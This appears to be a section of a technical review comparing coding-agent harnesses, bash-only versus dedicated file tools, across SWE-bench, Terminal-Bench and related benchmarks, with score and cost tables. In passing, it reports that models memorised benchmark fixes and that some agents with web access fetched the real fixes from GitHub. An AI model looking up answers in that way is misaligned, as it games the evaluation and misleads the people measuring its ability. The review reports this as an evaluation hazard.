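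The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, and OpenAI considers them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks in Vals AI's run, so unless Vals AI repaired the tests, the model must have solved at least 67 of the flawed ones. It could have guessed some of the required names, but it more likely memorized many of the others.

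There is direct evidence of such memory in earlier models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning shows it remembered the parameter from later versions of Django. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks. All three reproduced original fixes or exact details of some task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both for one task when given only its ID.

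Such memory makes interfaces harder to compare, because a model that has memorized which file contains the bug doesn't need a good search tool. The faulty tests distort comparisons less. If two agents both fail all 82 flawed tasks, a 5-point gap on the full benchmark would be a 6-point gap on the remaining 418. Evaluators also don't all use the same tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute that now rates SWE-bench Verified as "Flawed", counts only the 484 tasks it has validated on its own machines.

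OpenAI found much less memorisation in SWE-Bench Pro and recommends it instead. The benchmark's public part has 731 harder tasks in four programming languages. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Live-SWE-agent, which starts with only Bash, solved 45.8% of them. SWE-agent, which has hand-written tools for viewing and editing files, solved 43.6% with the same model. The difference could easily be due to chance.

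On SWE-Bench Pro, bash-only agents have caught up for some models, while other models still do much better in the harness that their developer built. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares OpenAI's Codex with Terminus-2, an agent that can only use a terminal. GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% with Codex and 50.5% with Terminus-2. The gap was larger for the smallest version of GPT-5.4, which scored 52.1% with Codex and 37.4% with Terminus-2, and for the older GPT-5, which scored about 25 points lower with Terminus-2. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% with Terminus-2, slightly more than the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported with its own set-up.

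## What changes when only the interface changes on coding tasks?

Two controlled studies from 2026 suggest that when a model is already good with a shell, dedicated tools change the cost of a coding task more than the chance of solving it. Models that are weaker with a shell can do much worse without those tools. Fan and colleagues found that with only bash, one open model lost 23 points on SWE-bench Verified, while another gained almost 4 points at half the cost. Yang and colleagues tested two commercial coding agents and found that success rates differed by less than 3 points between interfaces. The most restricted interface cost between 25% less and 14% more than the cheapest alternative.

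The previous section compared whole harnesses, which differ in their prompts, history handling and stopping rules as well as their tools. These two studies keep the same harness and change its tools.

### One loop, with and without dedicated tools

Fan and colleagues ran four open models in their own small harness: NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 at 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters, and Mistral-Medium-3.5 at 128 billion. One agent had bash and the seven dedicated tools for files, search and web pages, and the other had only bash. Both also had a planning tool for keeping a to-do list, a context window of 128,000 tokens and a limit of 300 steps. Each agent attempted every task once.

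The dedicated tools let the agent do almost nothing it couldn't already do with `cat`, `grep`, `sed` and `curl`. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026), a study of six tool architectures for coding agents, describes its simplest tool set as a repackaging of common shell actions. Any difference in results must therefore come from how the model expresses its actions and from the feedback it gets.

The change in the table is the success rate with bash only minus the success rate with tools, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference, based on a test that pairs the two agents' results on each task and corrects for the number of comparisons.

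| Benchmark | Model | With tools | Bash only | Change | Cost per task, tools / bash only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Nemotron 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | −15.0* | $0.09 / $0.03 |
| | Nemotron 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | −1.6 | $0.34 / $0.35 |
| | Nemotron 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | +3.6* | $2.33 / $1.11 |
| | Mistral | 68.6% | 45.4% | −23.2* | $3.14 / $1.72 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Nemotron 30B | 13.5% | 3.4% | −10.1* | $0.14 / $0.02 |
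| | Nemotron 120B | 28.1% | 23.6% | −4.5 | $0.28 / $0.41 |
| | Nemotron 550B | 44.9% | 50.6% | +5.6 | $2.43 / $1.70 |
| | Mistral | 37.1% | 43.8% | +6.7 | $2.22 / $2.75 |

On SWE-bench Verified, Nemotron 30B solved 75 fewer tasks with only bash than with the tools, and Mistral solved 116 fewer. Nemotron 550B solved 18 more with only bash. That lead is small, but of the 22 settings Fan and colleagues tried, bash-only also gave this model its highest score on both benchmarks. Most of the settings varied the context window and how the harness shortens old history.

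The interface can even change which model scores higher. On SWE-bench Verified, Mistral beats Nemotron 550B by 3 points with tools but trails it by 24 with bash alone.

Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so the two stronger models' gains of five and six tasks there are not significant. Mistral's gain is especially doubtful because, with the same tools and a much smaller context window of 32,000 tokens, it solved 38 tasks, just one fewer than with bash alone. A larger window shouldn't make the model worse, so the 33 tasks it solved in the main comparison may reflect an unlucky run.

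Bash alone was cheaper in five of the eight comparisons, but a run can also be cheap because the model gave up. Nemotron 30B cost a third as much with Bash alone on SWE-bench Verified, mostly because its runs ended early. Only Nemotron 550B combined a lower cost with a higher score. Its actual saving may be smaller, because Fan and colleagues list a single price for input tokens, while many vendors discount recently processed text, which is most of what shorter runs save.

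### Runs that never reach an edit

Nemotron 30B often called tools that it no longer had. When it wanted to read a file in the bash-only harness, it might write the first of these calls, although only the second could work:

```
{"name": "read_file", "arguments": {"path": "src/parser.py"}}
{"name": "bash",      "arguments": {"command": "cat src/parser.py"}}
```

On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its bash-only runs ended after calls of this kind, and the average run length fell from 71 turns to 15. Fan and colleagues attribute the calls to habits from training, but the harness may also have contributed. It normally returns tool errors to the model so it can correct itself, and Fan and colleagues don't explain why these calls ended the run instead. The harness does stop an agent that repeats the same failing call eight times, which may account for some cases. In others, a reply such as "no such tool,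 use bash" might have allowed the run to continue.

When Fan and colleagues removed the planning tool and its prompts but kept all the file tools, this model's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 25.2% to 13.6%, nearly as far as with bash alone. The median run lasted only five turns. Much of the loss with bash may therefore come from the model stopping early whenever it lacks support, rather than from anything specific to shells.

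Mistral seems to have a different problem with bash alone, often failing to find the right file. On SWE-bench Verified, 1.2% of its runs with tools ended without an edit to any source file, compared with 32.8% with bash alone. Most of its runs weren't quick exits, since the median length only fell from 53 turns to 47. Fan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 identify the earliest stage at which each failed run went wrong. The share of failed runs in which Mistral never found the right file rose from 16% with tools to 41% with bash alone. Because the number of failed runs also rose, from 157 to 273, the number of these failures rose from about 25 to 113. That increase accounts for roughly three-quarters of the extra failures.

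The next table separates runs that never edited a source file from those that did. The last two columns, calculated from the published totals, show the share of editing runs that solved the task.

| Model | No edit, with tools | No edit, bash only | Solved after editing, with tools | Solved after editing, bash only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 30B | 27.8% | 75.4% | 35% | 40% |
| Nemotron 120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 58% | 56% |
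| Nemotron 550B | 2.4% | 1.6% | 67% | 71% |
| Mistral | 1.2% | 32.8% | 69% | 67% |

Once an agent had started to edit, the interface made little difference. The two models that did much worse with bash lost ground almost entirely on runs that never reached an edit. This comparison slightly favors bash, because the bash runs that did reach an edit were probably on easier tasks, which may be why Nemotron 30B appears to do better with bash. These models could edit files with shell commands, whereas in 2024 SWE-agent's whole lead over a plain shell came from its special editor.

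The bash-only agent also lacked the file tools' automatic code check and their refusal to edit unread files. It had only an instruction to read a file back after changing it. But the missing checks can't explain much of the two large losses, because they don't apply to runs that make no edit. If the checks helped, they helped the agent with tools, which makes Nemotron 550B's lead with bash more convincing.

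Fan and colleagues attribute Mistral's better result on Terminal-Bench to its heavier use of bash there when all the tools were available. It sent 72% of its actions through bash, against 40% on SWE-bench Verified, so removing the other tools disrupted its usual way of working much less. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why Mistral couldn't search a repository with `grep` when it had to.

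### Fewer, larger actions

Nemotron 550B used the shell to combine steps. With bash alone, it made 32% fewer tool calls on SWE-bench Verified and 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench. A command like this one changes a file, runs the tests and returns only the end of the output:

```
python3 - <<'EOF'
from pathlib import Path
p = Path("src/parser.py")
p.write_text(p.read_text().replace("maxsplit=0", "maxsplit=1"))
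EOF
pytest tests/test_parser.py -q | tail -n 15
```

With dedicated tools, the same work takes at least two calls, one to edit the file and one to run the tests. The harness also requires the agent to read the whole file first.

The model also wrote more code at a time. In the median run on SWE-bench Verified, its largest edit grew from 18 lines to 54. It went back to previously edited files 1.5 times per task, compared with 4.6 times with the tools. On Terminal-Bench, the median run fell from 47 actions to 31, and the share of actions that wrote code rose from 16% to 27%.

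All four models made fewer repeated edits with bash alone, but not always because they worked more efficiently. Nemotron 30B went from 3.3 repeated edits per task to 0.4, largely because it made no edits in most runs. Edits also didn't generally become larger. The largest edit in the median run shrank from 26 lines to 13 for Nemotron 30B and from 87 to 68 for Mistral, and it hardly changed for Nemotron 120B. The automatic checks may have caused some of the repeated edits with tools, since an agent that learns of an unused import is likely to delete it.

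A shell lets a model combine operations, but the model may not do so. With bash alone, Nemotron 120B averaged 101 turns instead of 77 on SWE-bench Verified and 96 instead of 70 on Terminal-Bench, and it scored slightly lower on both. It seems to have been competent enough to keep working in a shell but not skilled enough to save turns by combining operations.

### Two commercial agents and three interfaces

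Yang and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.5. Each agent worked with three interfaces:

| Name in the study | What the agent could use |
|---|---|
| `baseline` | The product's default tools, including a shell |
| `bash_only` | A shell, plus tools for reading, finding and searching files |
| `code_only` | One tool, `execute_code`, which runs Python or Bash in a session that persists between calls |

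Despite its name, the `bash_only` agent lost only its editing tools. `code_only` is the stricter test because it replaces every built-in tool, including the shell, with a single tool that can run any Python or Bash code. Variables and loaded data stay in memory between calls, so the agent can load a large table once and keep working on it. As in the study by Fan and colleagues, every agent could run arbitrary programs.

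The repository tasks were 100 issues from SWE-bench, half from Django and Sphinx and half from scientific Python libraries. Yang and colleagues also wrote 93 computation tasks in areas such as data processing, enumeration and machine learning. A hidden program graded only the files that the agent produced. Each agent attempted every task three times with each interface, for a total of nearly 3,500 runs.

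To prevent leaks, the researchers also removed the repository's history, so an agent couldn't look up the real fix, and added the tests only after the agent had finished.

The table compares `code_only` with the cheaper of the other two interfaces in each case. An asterisk again marks a significant difference, and the costs account for vendors' discounts on repeated text.

| Tasks | Agent | Cheaper rival | Success | Cost | Input tokens | Output tokens |
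|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | `bash_only` | 0.0 points | −24.6%* | −33.6%* | −2.9% |
| Computation | Codex | `bash_only` | +2.5 points | −6.7% | −15.8%* | −2.7% |
| Repository | Claude Code | `baseline` | −1.7 points | +14.4% | +26.0% | +39.9%* |
| Repository | Codex | `baseline` | +0.3 points | −19.9%* | −24.8%* | −0.7% |

None of the differences in success is significant, but success rates on the computation tasks were too high to differ much. Claude Code solved 92 of the 93 tasks with all three interfaces, in at least two of three attempts each, and Codex solved 89. These tasks can therefore show differences in cost between interfaces, but very little about capability.

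The repository tasks are more informative. By the same two-in-three standard, each agent got the same result with all three interfaces on 91 of the 100 tasks. But Codex failed about 49 of them with every interface, which is surprising because its model, GPT-5.5, solves more than 80% of SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent. Half of these tasks may come from outside the Verified set, and the grading was strict. For instance, a run failed if files the agent had created prevented the harness from adding the hidden tests. Some tasks may have been nearly impossible in this set-up, which would hide any difference between interfaces on those tasks. If the interface can affect the result on only about half the tasks, a 2-point difference over all 100 would be about 4 points on that half.

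The headline savings are also measured against different baselines, so they don't show what happens when an agent loses its editing tools but keeps a shell. On computation tasks, `bash_only` cost less than the default tools, and `code_only` cost even less. On repository tasks with Codex, `bash_only` was the most expensive of the three, at 4.8% above the default. Removing tools doesn't save money by itself, but savings did appear when the agent did everything through one code tool.

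### Edit friction, batching and failed runs

Claude Code was the only agent for which `code_only` raised the average cost, and only on repository tasks. Yang and colleagues trace part of this to what they call edit friction. With its default tools, Claude Code can replace a line with one short call, while the `code_only` agent has to write a program that does the same. Roughly, the two look like this:

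```
{"name": "Edit", "arguments": {
   "file_path": "src/parser.py",
   "old_string": "maxsplit=0",
   "new_string": "maxsplit=1"}}
```

```
from pathlib import Path
p = Path("src/parser.py")
s = p.read_text()
assert s.count("maxsplit=0") == 1
p.write_text(s.replace("maxsplit=0", "maxsplit=1"))
```

The extra code makes the model's output longer, and output tokens cost more than input tokens. `code_only` added about 2,650 output tokens per run on tasks with smaller patches and about 6,400 on tasks with larger ones. Across tasks, the extra output rose with the extra text the agent wrote for its edits (rank correlation 0.49). Editing accounts for only part of the increase, since Yang and colleagues estimate that Claude wrote about 4,000 more tokens with `code_only` even when the patch size approached zero.

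Edit friction affects successful runs too, but most of the extra cost came from failed ones. On the 49 repository tasks that Claude Code solved with all three interfaces, `code_only` produced 44% more output tokens but cost only 4.1% more, a difference well within chance. The rest of the 14.4% cost increase comes from tasks that at least one interface failed. An agent that can't solve a task may keep trying for a long time, so a small inefficiency per turn adds up. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which failed runs used about ten times as much computing as successful ones.

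This also explains why an average increase of 14.4% isn't significant. `code_only` was cheaper on 44 of the 100 tasks, so the typical difference was small, but a minority of long runs raised the average. On one task, it cost $2.33 more. A developer would hardly notice the extra cost if the agent usually succeeds, but might if many of its tasks are hopeless.

With Codex, the same restriction saved about 20% on the same repository tasks. Yang and colleagues give two reasons. The first is batching, or putting several operations into one tool call. In a Sphinx task, the default agent sent three shell commands in parallel, while the `code_only` agent put the same three lookups into one script. The `code_only` agent averaged 17.1 tool calls per run, and the default agent averaged 22.9. With Claude Code, `code_only` made slightly more calls than the default (30.1 against 27.9), so Claude didn't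 batch its work in this way.

However, batching alone can't explain the saving. Codex called the model 18.0 times per run with `code_only` and 18.2 times with the default tools. The default agent already sent commands in parallel, so combining them in a script saved almost no turns. As in the invoice example, parallel calls can save as many turns as a program but may add much more text to the model's context.

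The second reason, control over output, therefore probably matters more. The typical tool result was equally long with both interfaces, but the longest ones were much shorter with `code_only`. The 99th percentile fell from about 40,000 characters, the limit Codex sets on command output, to about 17,000. In a Django task, the default agent's keyword search was so broad that it matched unrelated test data and hit the limit. The `code_only` agent's narrower search returned 1,514 characters. A single long result adds to the input of every later step because the text stays in the history.

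The default agent could have narrowed its search or added `head` to the command. Writing a script may encourage a model to decide what to print, but the study doesn't test that directly.

Another caveat about the Codex results is that Codex has no switch for disabling its patch tool, so the researchers could only tell the model in the prompt not to use it. In one round of repository runs, the model used the tool 344 times with the default interface, 7 times with `bash_only` and 4 times with `code_only`. It therefore mostly complied, although the count would miss edits that broke the rules in other ways.

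Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should restrict an agent to code for computation, and keep the editing tools for repository work with a low success rate. The evidence is strong for Claude Code on computation tasks, where `code_only` was cheaper on 85 of the 93 tasks. The median saving was about two cents per task. The evidence for keeping the editing tools is weaker because it depends on the one result that could be due to chance.

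### Why one study found large effects and the other almost none

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the large effects come from Nemotron 30B and Mistral. On SWE-bench Verified, the scores of Nemotron 120B and 550B changed by 1.6 and 3.6 points, not much more than those of the commercial agents.

Model strength is the most obvious difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are more capable than the open models, and their developers built them for agents that constantly use a shell. But general ability can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral had the best SWE-bench score of the four open models with tools and lost the most without them. Fan and colleagues say that tools help models with weaker bash skills, but they didn't test those skills separately, so for Mistral this explanation mostly restates the result.

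The studies also changed the interface by different amounts. The `bash_only` agents in the study by Yang and colleagues kept their tools for reading and searching files. Mistral had trouble with searching, so it might have done well with that interface. Codex's default interface is already close to a shell, since in the published examples it gathers information with shell commands, and its main dedicated tool applies patches. Removing that tool is a much smaller change than removing the seven tools in the other study.

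For these two frontier models, the small effect doesn't depend on the tools that `bash_only` kept, because the `code_only` agent lost all its built-in tools and still solved about as many tasks. Most likely, a sufficiently capable model can translate "read this file" or "replace this line" into whatever interface it has. Weaker or less adaptable models sometimes can't, and they fail outright instead of just working less efficiently.

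Running Mistral with the second study's three interfaces, or GPT-5.5 in the first study's harness, would test this, but neither team did so. Some support comes from office tasks, where Mak and colleagues detected no overall gain from adding typed tools to bash, although agents without a shell scored lower than agents with one.

### Adding tools to a bare shell

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, worked in the opposite direction, starting with a bash-only agent and having GPT-5.4 improve its harness over ten rounds. In each round, the agent attempted each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 twice. A second agent analysed the failures, and a third edited the harness and predicted which tasks each edit would fix. If the predicted fixes didn't appear in the next round, the system could undo the edit.

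The bash-only agent initially scored 69.7%, only 2 points behind OpenAI's Codex with the same model, and the final version reached 77.0%. Lin and colleagues tested each type of addition separately in the original agent to find out which ones mattered.

| Added to the bash-only agent | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.7% | – |
| Long-term memory | 75.3% | +5.6 |
| Tools | 73.0% | +3.3 |
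| Middleware | 71.9% | +2.2 |
| System prompt | 67.4% | −2.3 |
| All four | 77.0% | +7.3 |

The long-term memory consists of 12 written lessons from earlier rounds. The middleware, which is code that runs between the model and its tools, makes the agent check its work once more before finishing.

The row for tools doesn't show the value of a typed catalogue, because the system built a 1,364-line version of the shell tool. This version looks at files near each command and adds hints about the task's requirements to the output. The agent still acted by writing shell commands, but it got more informative feedback. The addition is therefore closer to the messages that SWE-agent attached to its commands than to the dedicated file tools of Fan and colleagues.

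The 3.3-point gain is also small, equal to six more successes in 178 attempts. It came from medium-difficulty tasks, where the score rose by 9 points. On hard tasks the score fell by 5 points, because a guard built into the new tool made the agent finish too soon.

All these scores probably overstate the benefit of the additions, because the system developed them on the same 89 tasks used to measure them. SWE-bench Verified is a better test because it played no part in their development. The complete harness solved 75.6% of the tasks there and the original bash-only agent 75.2%, a difference of two tasks out of 500. But the complete harness used 12% fewer tokens, so for GPT-5.4, too, the change affected token use more clearly than the success rate.

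Other models gained more from the same harness, at least on the Terminal-Bench tasks it was built for. DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 51.7% to 61.8% and Qwen 3.6 Plus from 56.2% to 62.5%, while GPT-5.4 gained only 2.3 points at two other reasoning settings. Lin and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can produce on its own much of what the harness would otherwise supply. But the weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, started at 36.5% and gained only 5.1 points, about half as much as DeepSeek V4 Flash.

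## How much does the choice of harness move a coding score?

With current models, changing the harness usually moves a coding score by less than five points, which is about as much as scores can vary between repeated runs in the same harness. Some pairings of model and harness differ by 8 to 30 points. When the cause is known, it is usually a fault in one harness or a habit of one model, not a general advantage of dedicated tools or of bash. Costs vary more. One harness can cost three or four times as much as another for the same model and tasks.

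Unlike the studies in the previous section, comparisons of whole harnesses can't attribute a difference in scores to the tools alone. Null results are more useful. If a bash-only harness scores about as well as several that add file and search tools, those tools probably contribute little, unless something else in each of the other harnesses cancels their benefit. Like the earlier coding studies, these comparisons also provide little evidence about agents without a shell.

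### Three models on SWE-Bench Pro V2

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and discarded 89, leaving 642. It also blocked all network access except to the model, so agents couldn't download the real fixes. It then tested three open models at their highest reasoning settings in mini-SWE-agent, which has only bash, and in Pi and OpenCode, two coding agents that add structured tools for reading, searching and editing.

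The table gives success rates and, in brackets, how many of the 51 hardest tasks were solved. The range is in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% (43) | 96.6% (44) | 96.4% (44) | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% (45) | 96.0% (41) | 97.7% (45) | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9% (29) | 84.1% (21) | 91.6% (32) | 7.5 |

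For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the harness hardly matters. Only one of the six pairwise differences between harnesses for these models is significant, the 1.7 points between Pi and OpenCode with Kimi K3, and both of those harnesses have dedicated tools. Up to half a point of that gap may come from grader crashes. Pi and OpenCode gave the agent a different copy of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, from the one the grader used. This mismatch crashed the grader in 13 runs, including five of Kimi K3's runs under Pi and two under OpenCode.

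Inkling is the exception. It scored 5.8 points lower with Pi than with mini-SWE-agent and 7.5 points lower than with OpenCode, and both differences are far too large to be luck. Dedicated tools alone can't explain this, because OpenCode has them too, and Inkling did slightly better with it than with bash alone. The cause must be something particular to Pi or to how Inkling uses it, which Dan and colleagues don't identify. Across all six comparisons between mini-SWE-agent and a richer harness, mini-SWE-agent is ahead by an average of 0.6 points.

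Mini-SWE-agent managed this with a handicap that has nothing to do with bash. In this version, it kills any command that runs for more than 30 seconds, while Pi and OpenCode have no such limit. Many test suites take longer than that, so the agent has to start them in the background and check on them later, for instance like this:

```
nohup pytest tests/ > /tmp/result.txt 2>&1 &
sleep 25; tail -n 5 /tmp/result.txt
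```

Each check takes time and may require another turn. The limit may be one reason why Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task with mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million with Pi. It can't increase token use much for every model, though, since GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million tokens with all three harnesses. The limit also didn't visibly lower either model's scores.

### What 0.3% of the variance means

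Dan and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in outcomes each factor explains. The task accounts for 32%, the model for 2.7%, the harness for 0.3% and particular pairings of model and harness for 0.4%. The remaining 65% is variation between runs that none of these factors explains. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which pools several agent benchmarks, similarly attributes about a third of the variance to differences in task difficulty.

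It is easy to read too much into the 0.3%. When each outcome is simply pass or fail, even a large difference between two harnesses explains little of the variance. If their success rates differ by $g$ around an average of $p$, both written as fractions, and each runs the same number of tasks, the harness explains

$$\frac{(g/2)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

of the total. For success rates of 60% and 40%, this is 0.01 divided by 0.25, or 4%. No developer would ignore a 20-point gap because it explains only 4% of the variance.

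In this test, the average scores over the three models were 94.3% with mini-SWE-agent, 92.2% with Pi and 95.2% with OpenCode. The harness explains 0.3% of the variance, which corresponds to this 3-point range, most of it due to Inkling. The models' averages range over 8.5 points, about three times as much. The model explains nine times as much variance as the harness because variance is calculated from squared differences.

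### Changing the harness and repeating a run

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured how much of the score difference between harnesses is ordinary variation between runs. They ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. The agents had no web access, because in early runs that allowed it, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the real fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts.

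On the 45 hardest tasks, switching the harness changed a median of 13% of outcomes, the same as repeating a run, while switching the model changed 26%. The agent also edited mostly the same files in a different harness, about as consistently as in a repeated run.

Four of the models also attempted 445 easier tasks, but the figures for Claude Opus 5.5 cover only the 391 that all three harnesses completed. Where a cell has two numbers, the second comes from a repeated run.

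| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | 95.1% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 82.9%, 84.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 78.2% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5%, 70.3% | 69.7% | 66.6% |

Average scores across the four models differ by 0.2 points between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2). This is strong evidence against a large general benefit from Claude Code's file tools, long system prompt and automatic shortening of history. Claude Code leads by about 2 points with Anthropic's own model, but that lead isn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

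The DeepSeek results show why the repeats matter. DeepSeek's three scores were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run, but in the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode. Anyone who had made only the second run would have reported a significant effect.

Qwen3.8-27B's low score in OpenCode is probably real, and the explanation is how OpenCode handles responses that reach the maximum length. Claude Code prompts the model to continue after such a response, but OpenCode doesn't. In OpenCode, 34 of this model's attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased the number of successes from 86 to 99 in 146 attempts, which falls just short of statistical significance.

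With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, however, OpenCode had the best results. It solved 27 in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. On the larger set, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart. OpenCode thus has both the largest deficit and the largest lead in the study, so a harness advantage measured on one model or set of tasks may not hold for another.

Liu and Han also removed either the editing tools or the shell from Claude Code. In both cases, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score on the 45 hardest tasks. The result without a shell is surprising because an agent normally needs one to run its tests. But with so few tasks, the study would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. A model that has memorised some of the fixes also has less need for tests.

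Two tests on other kinds of work also found no clearly better harness. One of them, *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026), compared harnesses on 65 tasks and found no significant differences. Claude Code and OpenCode differed by 0.1 points, while the best and worst of the three models were 12.7 points apart.

The other is METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It compared Claude Code and Codex with its own harnesses by randomly resampling the results many times. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the resamples. For GPT-5, METR used a harness in which several copies of the model propose and rate each action, and OpenAI's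 Codex beat it in only 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

METR suggests that these products do no better because their developers optimised them for work with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, although no user was present. Raising Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million hardly changed the estimate, so a shortage of tokens probably doesn't explain its result.

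### Chains of twenty requests

The coding benchmarks so far give an agent one task at a time. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gives it a chain of 20 requests for changes to one repository. Each request starts a new conversation, and the agent has to build on the code it left after the previous request, without receiving any feedback. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes every hidden test.

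Four models worked on 58 of these chains in mini-SWE-agent and three richer harnesses, with one attempt per chain. An asterisk marks a significant loss relative to mini-SWE-agent, meaning that the 95% interval lies entirely below parity.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Codex CLI | OpenHands SDK | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39 | 31* | 34 | 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32 | 28 | 32 | 23* |
| Kimi K3 | 30 | 27 | 28 | 22 |
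| GLM-5.3-Flash | 32 | 15* | 22* | 24* |

The richer harnesses completed no more chains than mini-SWE-agent with any model, and in 5 of the 12 comparisons they completed significantly fewer. The losses range from zero to 29.3 points, but chains magnify small differences. If mistakes were independent, an agent that gets each request right 97% of the time would complete 54% of 20-request chains without a mistake, while one that gets each right 95% of the time would complete 36%. A 2-point harness effect on single tasks could therefore appear as an 18-point effect on chains.

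GLM-5.3-Flash accounts for three of the five significant losses. It broke previously passing tests in 36% to 62% of chains in the richer harnesses, compared with 26% in mini-SWE-agent. This looks more like a mismatch between model and harness than a property of the model, which is what Cuadron and Gupta call it. The rate depends heavily on the harness, and in the single-task study the model did about equally well with Claude Code, OpenCode and bash alone.

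For the other models, much of the difference disappears under a stricter count, in which every request must pass at its own step and nothing may break later. By that count, the three models together completed 68 of 174 chains with mini-SWE-agent, 68 with Codex, 71 with OpenHands and 58 with Pi. Mini-SWE-agent's lead over Codex and OpenHands therefore comes from chains that went wrong but recovered by the end. That might reflect an ability to repair earlier mistakes, but with one attempt per chain it could also be luck.

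Pi's total is low at least partly because it sets no time limit on commands. Four chains stalled for more than two hours in a single shell call and counted as failures. Mini-SWE-agent's short limit prevents such stalls, though it may be inconvenient for long tests. Mini-SWE-agent was also the harness for the main experiments on this benchmark, so Cuadron and Gupta may have had more practice making it run smoothly.

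### Why the leaderboard shows larger differences

The public SWE-bench leaderboard suggests that the harness matters much more. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 entries for SWE-bench Verified without running any agents. For models that appear with at least two harnesses, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores is 15.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears with nine harnesses, with scores from 33.6% to 63.4%.

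The contrast with the 0.3% from SWE-Bench Pro V2 is partly statistical. If scores averaged 50%, a 15.6-point gap between two harnesses would explain only 2.4% of the variance. A range also grows with the number of entries. If scores varied at random along a bell curve, the range of nine scores would average about 2.6 times the range of two. But the median range for one model was 15.6 points on the leaderboard and 1.7 points in SWE-Bench Pro V2, so most of the contrast must have other causes.

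Teams choose what to submit, and they tune the model and harness together. Some systems also make several attempts at a task and select the best patch, which can raise a score considerably without any change in tools. The leaderboard doesn't consistently record the number of attempts, and only 61 of its 134 entries have a single usable label for the model.

When the same harness and model were submitted more than once, their scores differed by a median of 5.4 points. There are only five such cases, and the differences reflect both chance and changes the team made between submissions. In one case, three entries with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 39.6%, 55.4% and 62.8%. Evidently, very different versions of a harness can share a name, and their scores can differ almost as much as those of nine separate harnesses.

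The entries also date from 2023 to 2025, when models had more trouble with a plain shell. Age isn't a complete explanation, because scores for Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, still vary by 19.8 points across eight harnesses. But the controlled tests are much better evidence about harnesses today, because they use newer models and give each harness a similar number of attempts. The leaderboard shows that a published score depends on more than the model, but it can't separate the effect of tools from everything else the teams did.

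### A controlled study with large differences

Not all controlled tests find small effects. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) tested three small open models in six harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the number of tasks solved, which is also the percentage.

| Harness | Devstral Small | GLM-4.7-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 22 | 49 | 57 |
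| SWE-agent | 31 | 51 | 22 |
| OpenHands | 54 | 42 | 63 |
| OpenCode | 44 | 51 | 61 |
| Agentless | 17 | 23 | 39 |
| AutoCodeRover | 27 | 28 | 19 |

Each model's scores with its best and worst harnesses are 28 to 44 points apart. Unlike ordinary agents, AutoCodeRover and Agentless lead the model through set stages, such as finding the faulty code and then writing a patch, and Zhao and colleagues left out the stages that check a patch with tests. Without these two harnesses, the gap falls to 9 points for GLM-4.7-Flash but is still 41 for Qwen3-Coder-Next and 32 for Devstral Small.

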